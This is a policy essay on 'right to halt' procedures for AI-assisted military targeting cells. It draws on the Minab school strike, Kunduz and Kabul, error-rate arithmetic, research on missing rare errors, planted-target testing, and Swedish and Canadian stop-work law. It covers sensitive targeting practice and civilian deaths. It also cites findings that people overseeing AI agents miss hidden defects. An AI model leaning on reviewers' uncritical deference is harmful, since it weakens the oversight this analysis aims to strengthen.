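The U.S. Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called DASH. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment, the best tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. In the second experiment, according to the Department of War, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These results concern battle plans, such as how a bomber should approach and what support it needs, and a viable plan can still send the bomber to the wrong target, such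 as a school.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders can't work out a rate from the strikes themselves. In a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argued that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

It is therefore worth trying other error rates while leaving the reviewers as they were:

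| Share of nominations that are wrong | Correct halts | False halts | Wrong targets that pass | Share of halts that are correct | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 50 | 53% | 47.5 |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 10 | 17% | 29.5 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 25.5 |

Better software greatly reduces the number of wrong targets that pass, but it does not reduce false halts, because those come from doubts about valid targets. As the software improves, the right to halt will therefore look more like a nuisance.

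### Five people, one screen

The 50% catch rate depends on the five reviewers judging independently, which they won't do if they all look at the same image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first.

Suppose only a share *s* of wrong targets show any sign of the error on the shared screen. If each reviewer still notices 13% of all wrong targets, she must notice 0.13/*s* of those that show a sign. A team of five then catches *s* × [1 − (1 − 0.13/*s*)⁵] of all wrong targets.

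| Share of errors visible on the shared screen | Caught by five reviewers | Caught by ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% |
| 25% | 24% | 25% |
| 13% | 13% | 13% |

When a quarter of the errors are visible, doubling the team from five to ten raises the share of wrong targets it catches by less than one percentage point. If one of the original five instead checked a separate source and caught 13% of the wrong targets there, independently of her colleagues, the team's rate would rise from 24% to about 34%. At Minab, having more people read the same nine-year-old data would probably have helped little, but one person looking at the school's website might have caught the error.

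Software can be the source that everyone shares. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies correlated errors as the most dangerous kind, for example when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI output. It also argues that even an imperfect AI system can make the whole safer by auditing people's work, because its mistakes are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. For that to hold in a targeting cell, the auditing software would have to use different data from the software that nominated the target.

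Shared screens can also make the right to halt look more efficient than it is. If all five reviewers always reacted alike, they would call only about 12 halts a day, and 21% would be correct, up from 17%. But they would miss more than 17 of the 20 wrong targets.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a target is wrong, *D* the cost of delaying a valid strike, and *H* the harm of striking a wrong target. If the analyst calls a halt, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*, because the delay costs something only if the target was valid. If she lets the strike go ahead, the expected cost is *pH*. Halting is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

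*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If striking a wrong target is 20 times as bad as delaying a valid strike, the threshold for calling a halt is a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8%, that the target is wrong. The analyst should call a halt above that threshold, even if she thinks the target is very probably valid.

In the example, 17% of halted targets are wrong, far above the threshold. The 49 false halts cause harm worth 49*D*, while the 10 correct ones prevent harm worth 200*D*. Among the targets that nobody halts, only about 1.1% are wrong, so letting those strikes go ahead is reasonable.

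One person's doubt is enough to justify a halt. If only one of five independent reviewers doubts a target, the chance that it is wrong is still about 14%. Requiring a second person to agree before anything stops would cut false halts from 49 a day to about one, but the team would catch fewer than three of the 20 wrong targets instead of 10. At 20 to 1, the additional wrong targets missed outweigh the false halts avoided.

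The formula assumes that reviewers always recognise a wrong target. If they recognise one only half the time, a halt prevents half as much harm, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Poor reviewers therefore make halts less worthwhile, even when the people calling them are just as good.

The threshold also depends on the kind of strike. If a missile launcher's escape would do as much harm as striking the wrong vehicle, the threshold is 50%, and an ordinary doubt shouldn't stop the strike. If delaying a strike on a warehouse by a day would do almost no harm, *H* might be 1,000 times *D*, and the threshold falls to 0.1%. Even a target that nobody has doubted would be worth checking again, which is a good argument for the scheduled pause.

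Nobody can measure *D* and *H* on a single scale, and a commander and a human rights lawyer would choose very different ratios. They may not need to agree on one, because the halts in the example do more good than harm overall as long as a wrong strike is at least five times as bad as a delay. If the software were wrong only 0.2% of the time, a wrong strike would have to be at least about 50 times as bad.

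### Why people miss rare errors

These calculations hold each reviewer's performance fixed, but people search differently when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched images when the target was present about half the time and when it was much rarer, usually present in 2% to 5% of cases. Earlier experiments found that making targets rare could raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

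The researchers separated two possible causes, sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from everything else) and the criterion (how much evidence she needs before reporting one). Rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand more evidence, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because the most extreme results came from small studies.

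A reviewer who notices 13% of wrong targets and doubts 1% of valid ones has a sensitivity of about 1.2 on the standard scale. If she kept that sensitivity but relaxed her criterion until she doubted 3% of valid targets, she would notice about 25% of the wrong ones. Five such reviewers would catch 15 of the 20 wrong targets instead of 10, but they would also call about 138 false halts, and the desks would need 77 hours a day. The cell would therefore have to add desks before urging everyone to speak up more.

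When 17% of halted targets are wrong, reviewers find a real error fairly often. But if there are so many false halts that only 2% are wrong, errors are as rare for reviewers as they were in the original queue, and reviewers may start to miss them too.

A wrong targeting folder is probably harder to spot than the targets in these experiments, because it has no standard appearance and the participants knew what their target looked like. The rarest kinds of error may be the hardest to spot. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared.

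Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers in a targeting cell seldom learn about the errors they missed, but they do hear about their halts, and five out of six will have been false. That could easily teach them to call fewer. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, by contrast, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report tumours too readily. A cell could give its reviewers a regular summary of both their false halts and the errors they missed in exercises.

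Most other remedies have done little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, two later studies found that bursts also improved sensitivity among baggage screeners and people who screen for cervical cancer. The benefit wears off within a few dozen cases, so a burst at the start of a shift would not help for long.

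Changing the question looks more promising. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick whatever looked most like a target every time, even when there was none. This greatly reduced the effect and needed no training. A team pausing before approval could likewise ask each member to name the weakest piece of evidence for the target, instead of asking whether anyone objects. Nobody appears to have tried this with target folders, but it would require almost no resources.

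### What to count

A cell can calculate four measures from its log. The first is halts per 1,000 nominations, which is 59 in the example. A low count is as ambiguous here as it is offshore or at Toyota, so comparing shifts may be more informative than the total. If one shift calls 60 halts and another calls four on similar targets, somebody should find out why.

In the example, the review upholds 17% of halts, meaning that it finds those targets wrong. A commander shouldn't set a goal for this percentage, because reviewers could raise it by halting only the most obvious errors, and better software would lower it through no fault of theirs. The desk may also uphold too few halts, so people outside the cell should recheck a sample of its decisions.

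Time to answer is best measured by the share of queries that the responder resolves before the cut-off, because the average could be four minutes even if nobody answered several calls in time.

The fourth measure is the override rate, which matters even when it is low. If the restart authority overrode three of each day's 59 halts, chosen at random, the cell would strike a wrong target about every other day.

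None of these measures shows how many wrong targets pass without a halt. Rechecking a random sample of the targets that passed would, but very slowly. At an error rate of 1.1%, staff would spend 100 hours rechecking 200 targets to find about two errors. Asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who supervised AI agents often expressed high confidence after missing a hidden defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds didn't correct this.

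The gap between recorded and observed use of the surgical checklist suggests that a log can also be wrong, so the cell needs a test that doesn't depend on its own records.

### Planting bad targets

In a seeded test, the organisers put targets they know to be wrong into an exercise queue and see whether anyone halts them. The queue must have no connection to real weapons, because a planted target that reached a live list could get people killed.

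A test with five planted targets can expose a very bad cell, but it is too small to measure an ordinary cell's catch rate precisely. If the true catch rate is 50%, all five targets will get through uncaught only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If it is 13%, as it would be if all five reviewers reacted alike, all five will get through about half the time. So five misses are strong evidence of a problem. But three catches out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted targets.

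Planting all the wrong targets at once would spoil the measurement. Chen and Howe tested a similar idea for breast screening, using simple artificial images. They added known targets, raising the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, and told the participants why. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as under the usual system of two readers. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. A cell that planted wrong targets at that rate would measure how people behave when errors are common. Planting ten in every 1,000 would raise the share of wrong targets only from 2% to about 3%, and the test would take ten exercise days at the example's pace.

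The organisers should also spread out the planted targets. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that catching one planted target could put reviewers on alert for the next.

The kind of error planted matters as much as the number. The German surgical teams were much better at catching an error in the patient's sex than one in the patient's age. A cell that planted only obvious errors, such as tanks in hospital car parks, would get a misleadingly high score. It should include plausible errors, such as a depot that became a clinic last spring. It should also include some high-priority targets that the commander is keen to strike, because the Richmond workers stopped small jobs but not the process unit.

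After each miss, somebody should ask the reviewers privately whether they had noticed anything. Reviewers who saw nothing need better evidence or more time, while those who saw the error and stayed silent need a different commander, or at least different treatment from their current one.

Planted calls could test how the system responds to a halt. The organisers would ask an analyst to call a halt on a target, without telling the responder or the restart authority that the call was a test. If the target was wrong, the organisers could see whether the desk upheld the halt and how long it took to reach the crew. If the target was valid, they could see how people treated the analyst afterwards.

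Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing the AI model alone is not enough, because it may behave very differently inside a hurried targeting operation. They want the model tested together with its data and screens, the people, the command structure and the pace of work. The exercise should therefore run at the speed of a real campaign, with the real software and the officers who would be in charge. It also needs organisers from outside the cell, and the Pentagon has fewer obvious candidates now that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has shrunk, from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

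## How halts and warnings get ignored

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to press reports, an American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, and the military's databases contained warnings that information on Iranian targets was out of date, but neither stopped the strike. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

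### The morning of the strike

An Associated Press (AP) reconstruction, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (July 2026), describes the events of a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached Minab, staff at a school there decided to send the children home and started phoning parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

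The first missile hit at about 11:16, according to a teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), and the second less than a minute later. Many parents said they got half an hour's notice or less. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room for protection, and the second missile hit that part of the building.

The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which Just Security says only the United States is known to operate in this war. A ship's crew firing a Tomahawk works from coordinates and can't look at the target first, as a pilot sometimes can. So the last person who could have recognised a playground was probably someone handling the target folder.

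Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while other reports gave 168 as the total. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the upper limit at 168. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because it checked the names against independent sources. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

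### A note in the wrong system

The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

Bloomberg reported that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the tool had no link to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

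That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

An American official gave the AP a similar account. One analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but the discovery did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies to reach the people developing the target.

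### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that a different warning did reach senior officers. Three sources said the officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the messages for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

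Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarised the CNN report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. On this account, both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. But Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets just before the war and in its first weeks. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many other targets had not been updated when the war began, and the data on some of them, including the Minab site, was about ten years old.

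Updating the launchers first was sensible. Striking the remaining sites without an update is much harder to defend, because buildings don't move. The best argument for haste is that boats or people at the naval base might have left after the first day, but that applies to only some fixed targets.

The government was also partly responsible for the shortage of time. In a letter of 13 July, a group of senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (U.S. Senate (2026)). If checking a site took an analyst one hour, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in 20 hours each. The real checks may take much longer than an hour, but they would have to take many times longer to fill several weeks.

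The Bloomberg and CNN reports are compatible, but they describe different failures. The analyst's note contained the crucial fact about this site but had no effect. The database warnings reached the right people but apparently indicated only that the data was old, so the commanders who bypassed them may not have known that a school was involved.

The warnings also covered many targets at once, which would have made them easier to dismiss. Staff who see the same alert on target after target may start to treat it as a formality, as the water utility crews did with checklist items that nobody could meet.

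### The staff cuts and Maven

Bloomberg published a second investigation in September, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter that is openly hostile to the administration.

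The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica had reported similar cuts in March, but said Central Command had refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

Former staff told ProPublica that, under the old arrangements, they would have started months before the war to map where civilians lived and worked, and would have updated the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

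According to Bloomberg, some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also draws on CNN, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Maven may not have displayed the databases' warnings, or the warnings may have gone to people other than those relying on Maven.

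Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may well be right about its responsibilities, but if so, some of the staff were counting on a check that did not exist.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. By November the company was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such features were missing before partly because militaries rarely ask for them (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

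Accounts also differ on the software's part in choosing the target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, while Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Both could be right if Maven recommended the site because people had left it in the database as a military facility.

### The unpublished inquiry

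President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. Within days, an American official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. According to NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). But Central Command still had the report in July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN).

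Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all available imagery and other intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. An American official disagreed, saying the investigation was meant to replace that stage. He blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more study.

Only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, so commanders still ordering strikes on Iran couldn't use it to avoid the same mistake.

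The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in the summer that the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

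None of these reports names the commanders who bypassed the warnings or establishes whether they considered the Minab site individually. It is also unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list, or whether anyone requested the optional vetting that checks what a building is for. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping that vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

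None of the reports describes anyone in the cell trying to halt the strike. Perhaps nobody tried, or perhaps somebody told the investigators about an attempt that appears only in the unpublished report. The case for an independent restart authority would be much stronger if an analyst asked for the target to come off the list and her commander refused, whereas more imagery and better databases would matter more if nobody doubted the site.

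### Kunduz and Kabul

The military was much more open about two earlier mistakes. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, the American commander there, summarised the military's inquiry the following month.

The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list. They were looking for a different building, which they believed the Taliban held. They moved away from the city because they thought somebody had fired a missile at them. From that distance, the coordinates they had received pointed their sensors to an open field, so they picked the nearest large building that seemed to fit the description. When they flew closer, the same coordinates pointed to the intended building, but they stuck with the one they had picked.

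One minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody realised the coordinates matched a hospital on it. The firing began at 2:08. At 2:20 the charity called to say its hospital was under attack, but headquarters did not understand the mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. The inquiry found that the attack lasted 29 minutes, while ProPublica says it lasted more than an hour.

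On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul that the drone's operators believed was carrying a bomb. The strike killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, including seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the mistake to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

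Said found that the drone's video had shown a child at the scene two minutes before launch. Nobody watching noticed the child, and he thought the child was easy to miss at the time. CNN reported in 2021 that the CIA had warned that civilians were probably present, but only seconds before the missile hit. The Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks of the strike.

### Five ways a halt can fail

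A halt depends on somebody noticing a problem, saying so, and reaching the right person in time, and on nobody brushing the doubt aside. It can therefore fail in five ways, each of which leaves a different sign:

| What goes wrong | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | Reviewers miss planted errors and say afterwards that they saw nothing | A second source, and a scheduled check on the age of the evidence |
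| Nobody voices the doubt | Reviewers admit in private to doubts that are not in the log | Protection for callers, and a fixed turn to speak |
| The signal reaches the wrong place | A correction exists in a system that the cell does not use | One record for each place, with corrections that follow it |
| Somebody overrides it | Strikes go ahead with warnings still open, or closed without new evidence | A separate restart authority, and a written reason for each target |
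| It comes too late | Calls arrive after the cut-off or after release | Earlier checks, and a tested route to the crew |

The right to halt a strike can't help when nobody notices the problem, as in Kabul. Similarly, according to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information about Minab had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new images with old ones.

Lewis told Newsweek that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". After Kabul, Said proposed adding people whose job is to challenge the team. Software could also help challenge some assumptions. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the Minab building as a school since at least 2013, so even a crude check might have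 caught the error.

The second problem is that someone has a doubt and doesn't voice it. A right to halt addresses this problem more directly than the others. This problem is also the hardest to detect afterwards, because unspoken doubts leave no record. No public evidence shows that anyone kept quiet about Minab, but the workers at Richmond show how easily it could happen. They had the right to stop the job and left the decision to their managers.

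The treatment of other people who bring bad news matters as much as the written rule. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump by concluding that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities. Its director later lost his job. Bryant criticised the cuts to civilian protection in two newspapers, and the Pentagon put him on leave. An analyst deciding whether to halt a strike would probably know about both cases, and a written promise of protection might not reassure her.

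The analyst who recorded the changes at Minab in 2019 spoke up, but the information went to the wrong place. A right to halt a strike would not have helped then, because there was no strike to halt. The analyst needed a way to put a standing halt on the building, so that if somebody nominated it as a target seven years later, the doubt would appear in the folder and block the target until a person had dealt with it.

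A cell's staff could easily test for this problem by entering a harmless made-up correction for an exercise site in each intelligence tool and checking whether it appears in the exercise folder. At Kunduz, the hospital's coordinates reached a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but somebody still had to compare the two, which software can do in less than a second.

If CNN's sources are right, an override was the decisive failure at Minab. Under the model procedure, the 30-day limit would have blocked the target. Anyone who saw the old date could also have halted the strike, and the approver could not have lifted the halt.

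If an officer overrides the warnings on a whole list of targets with one decision, it might not look like an override, and a log could record it as a single entry or not at all. The officer should therefore have to lift the warning on each target separately, signing their name and giving a reason each time. Signing for hundreds of targets would be tedious, but the officer might spend some of that time looking at the pictures of them.

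Still, the pressure in CNN's account came from the top of the Pentagon. A commander's order can bind the officers below, but not the leaders above demanding more targets. Those leaders could change the 30-day limit to ten years, or cancel the procedure on the eve of a war. Only a law, like the one that protects offshore workers, could prevent that. So a right to halt strikes might have saved the school if a commander in the region had bypassed the warnings on his own initiative, but it would have been much weaker against orders from Washington.

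Whether a warning arrives in time depends partly on luck. If the CIA's warning in Kabul came only seconds before impact, it was too late for any procedure to help much. But in Kunduz, the gunship kept firing after the hospital called. If whoever answered the phone had been able to halt the attack immediately and check afterwards, and the order had taken two minutes to reach the crew, the firing would have stopped about 15 minutes earlier.

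But Kunduz also shows a flaw in the model procedure. When people are under fire or about to be, the procedure lets only the controller and aircrew stop a strike. Headquarters believed that troops on the ground urgently needed the gunship's support, so the person on the telephone might not have been allowed to call a halt. Anyone who receives a credible report that a strike is hitting a hospital, a school or another protected place should be able to stop the firing, even when troops nearby are in danger.

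## How a halt right can be abused

If anyone who hears that a strike is hitting a hospital can stop it, an enemy fighter could get a strike stopped by telephoning headquarters and pretending to be a doctor. People in the targeting cell could also halt strikes to obstruct a campaign or protect themselves, and their leaders could use the halt right to pass on the blame for a bad strike.

### Halts called for the wrong reasons

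An analyst who opposes the whole war could halt every target she sees, and one with a grudge could keep halting a rival's nominations. Analysts would probably abuse the right more often by halting anything slightly doubtful to avoid blame later.

Managers at GM and Virginia Mason feared constant stoppages before they tried letting everyone stop the work. Sweden has records of what happens when the law gives people that power. Chapter 6, section 7 of its Work Environment Act, which Regeringskansliet (the government offices) publishes, lets a safety representative stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health if the employer doesn't remove the danger at once when asked. The representative is usually an employee chosen by the local union.

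The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains what happens after a representative stops work. The representative may order the stop aloud but must put the reason in writing. If the employer accepts the stop, work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, the employer calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and decides whether the stop should continue. Either side can appeal that decision.

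Arbetsmiljöverket, as the authority is called in Swedish, publishes yearly counts of the disputed stops. It also counts the cases in which a representative asked it to rule on a problem without stopping the work:

| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections after them | Requests without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 |
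| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 |

Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, according to figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). That is roughly one disputed stop a year for every 1,000 representatives. Even in 2021, during the pandemic, only 30 disputed stops concerned the coronavirus. Over the five years, representatives used the milder request about five times as often as the disputed stop.

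The true number of stops is higher, because employers don't have to report the ones they accept. The authority doesn't publish the share of disputed stops that it upheld, and it often gets the two sides to settle without a ruling. The most common reasons in 2025 were threats and violence, and the indoor environment. Nothing in the figures suggests that representatives routinely use stops as a bargaining tactic, but a count of stops doesn't measure motives.

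*Dom nr 29/15* (2015), a judgment of the Swedish Labour Court (Arbetsdomstolen), concerns a stop that looked to the employer like part of a feud. The bus company Arriva took over a depot near Stockholm in August 2012. Delays and cancellations followed, passengers complained, and relations between drivers and traffic controllers became very bad. In January 2013 the drivers' chief safety representative issued a stop barring one controller from contact with drivers. He suspended it when managers promised a meeting, then reimposed it when the controller wouldn't take part. The authority lifted it the next day.

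Arriva then presented the union with about 50 incidents involving the representative and asked it to remove him. The union refused and sued the company for obstructing his work. The union lost because Arriva had criticised him without threatening action against him, and the court never decided whether the criticism was fair. The union defended the stop by pointing out that the authority later found Arriva's rules against abusive treatment unclear. So the stop may have been part of a quarrel and also drawn attention to a real problem.

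Laws on refusing dangerous work also provide evidence, although they mostly cover a worker's own task. In 2013, when Canada's government was narrowing the legal definition of danger, it said that more than 80% of refusals under federal law in the previous ten years had involved no danger, even after appeals. This figure doesn't establish widespread abuse, because workers can be honestly wrong and refusals that employers settled themselves never reached a ruling. A targeting cell could also benefit from a halt right with a similar record. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a delay, halts would be worthwhile even if only one in five were correct.

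Canadian federal law has a sensible way to punish abuse without frightening honest workers. An employer may discipline a worker for refusing work only after all investigations and appeals are over, and must show that the worker wilfully abused the right.

American workers have weaker protection. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and they received written reprimands. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them, but warned that a worker who relies on it risks dismissal if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith. Under that standard, an analyst would have good reason to keep quiet about a doubt she couldn't defend in court.

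Swedish safety representatives risk less. *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a form from the paper workers' union Pappers for recording a stop, quotes the law that exempts them from liability for damage a stop causes. LO, the trade union confederation, says that workers left idle keep their full pay if the representative had grounds for the stop. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, reports that one safety representative received substantial damages after a dismissal.

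Sweden does not extend this power to all military work, however. According to the commentary in Legislationline's *Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977), safety representatives could not interrupt military exercises under the law as it stood in 2005. A current handbook from Försvarsmakten, the Swedish armed forces, lists the parts of the Act that apply to operations abroad. Representatives there can still ask for a hazard to be removed, but the list omits the section on stopping work.

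Sweden's decision to withhold safety stops from its forces in the field counts against a halt right in wartime, since the country has long experience with them. But if the Swedish rule had applied there, a union's representative could have suspended an operation until a civilian inspectorate ruled on it, perhaps a day later. An analyst's halt would go to an officer at the same headquarters, who could review it within the hour.

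Blatant obstruction in a targeting cell should be fairly easy to spot. Each reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 nominations calls about 12 halts a day. Someone calling 50 would use up nearly all the spare review time, but would also stand out on the first day. If a reviewer added only three needless halts a day, the increase would be hard to tell from chance variation for about two weeks. She could cause a lot of delay in that time by halting strikes on the most important targets.

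Somebody outside the cell should therefore compare reviewers who see the same targets by how many halts each one calls and how many of those turn out to be right. They should talk to any reviewer whose numbers stand out before drawing conclusions, because a person with a better source will also call more halts than her colleagues. Only wilful abuse should lead to punishment, as in Canada.

These safeguards have drawbacks. Some obstruction will go unpunished because motives are hard to prove, and honest staff may call fewer halts once they know that someone is counting them. The person who counts the halts should not write the staff's evaluations.

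### "Anyone could have stopped it"

After a bad strike, a general could truthfully tell reporters that any of the 20 people in the cell had the right to stop it and that none of them did. This would make the strike look like the analysts' failure, even if the general had demanded more targets than anyone could check.

The same thing can happen in civilian industries. Havinga and colleagues, citing Khalifa (2015), point out that stop-work policies often oblige workers to stop as well as supporting them when they do, and give employers a way to hold them accountable if there is an accident. Many companies require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which a manager can produce after an accident.

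Greenshields describes stop-work cards and the andon cord as symbols of a shift in authority to the people who do the dirty and dangerous work. Blame can shift to them too, while those at the top still decide staffing and pace.

A junior analyst would be easy to blame. The software may record that she opened the folder, while the cell's log would show no halt from her and her training record would show that she knew how to call one. An investigator who already knows that the building was a school may immediately see a playground in her image. If the order had made halting a duty, prosecutors could consider charging her with dereliction under Article 92, which covers neglect as well as deliberate failure.

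But even a careful reviewer would often miss wrong targets. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses about 17 of the day's 20 wrong targets, and ten get past every reviewer. A reviewer who had to look at all 1,000 nominations in a 12-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each. After any of those ten strikes, an inquiry could name five people who had failed to halt it, but punishing them would not give the next shift any more time.

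The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. An analyst who has the right to halt strikes but less than a minute to use it would fit that description.

American forces have not always blamed junior staff. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, after the Kunduz hospital attack, and nobody after the Kabul strike. A halt right could change this by letting leaders blame junior staff for failing to halt a strike.

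Blame from above would also lead to needless halts. If commanders punish analysts for bad strikes they let through but never for mistaken halts, an analyst's safest choice is to halt the strike on every target she hasn't had time to check. Leaders who use the right to protect themselves would then cause the many halts they feared.

One warning sign is that leaders praise the halt right in public but leave the responder's post empty or keep shortening the time for each target. Another is that investigators start by asking who failed to object. They should first establish how many targets the cell had to process, what evidence each person could see, and who set the pace. The order should state that failing to call a halt is not an offence in itself.

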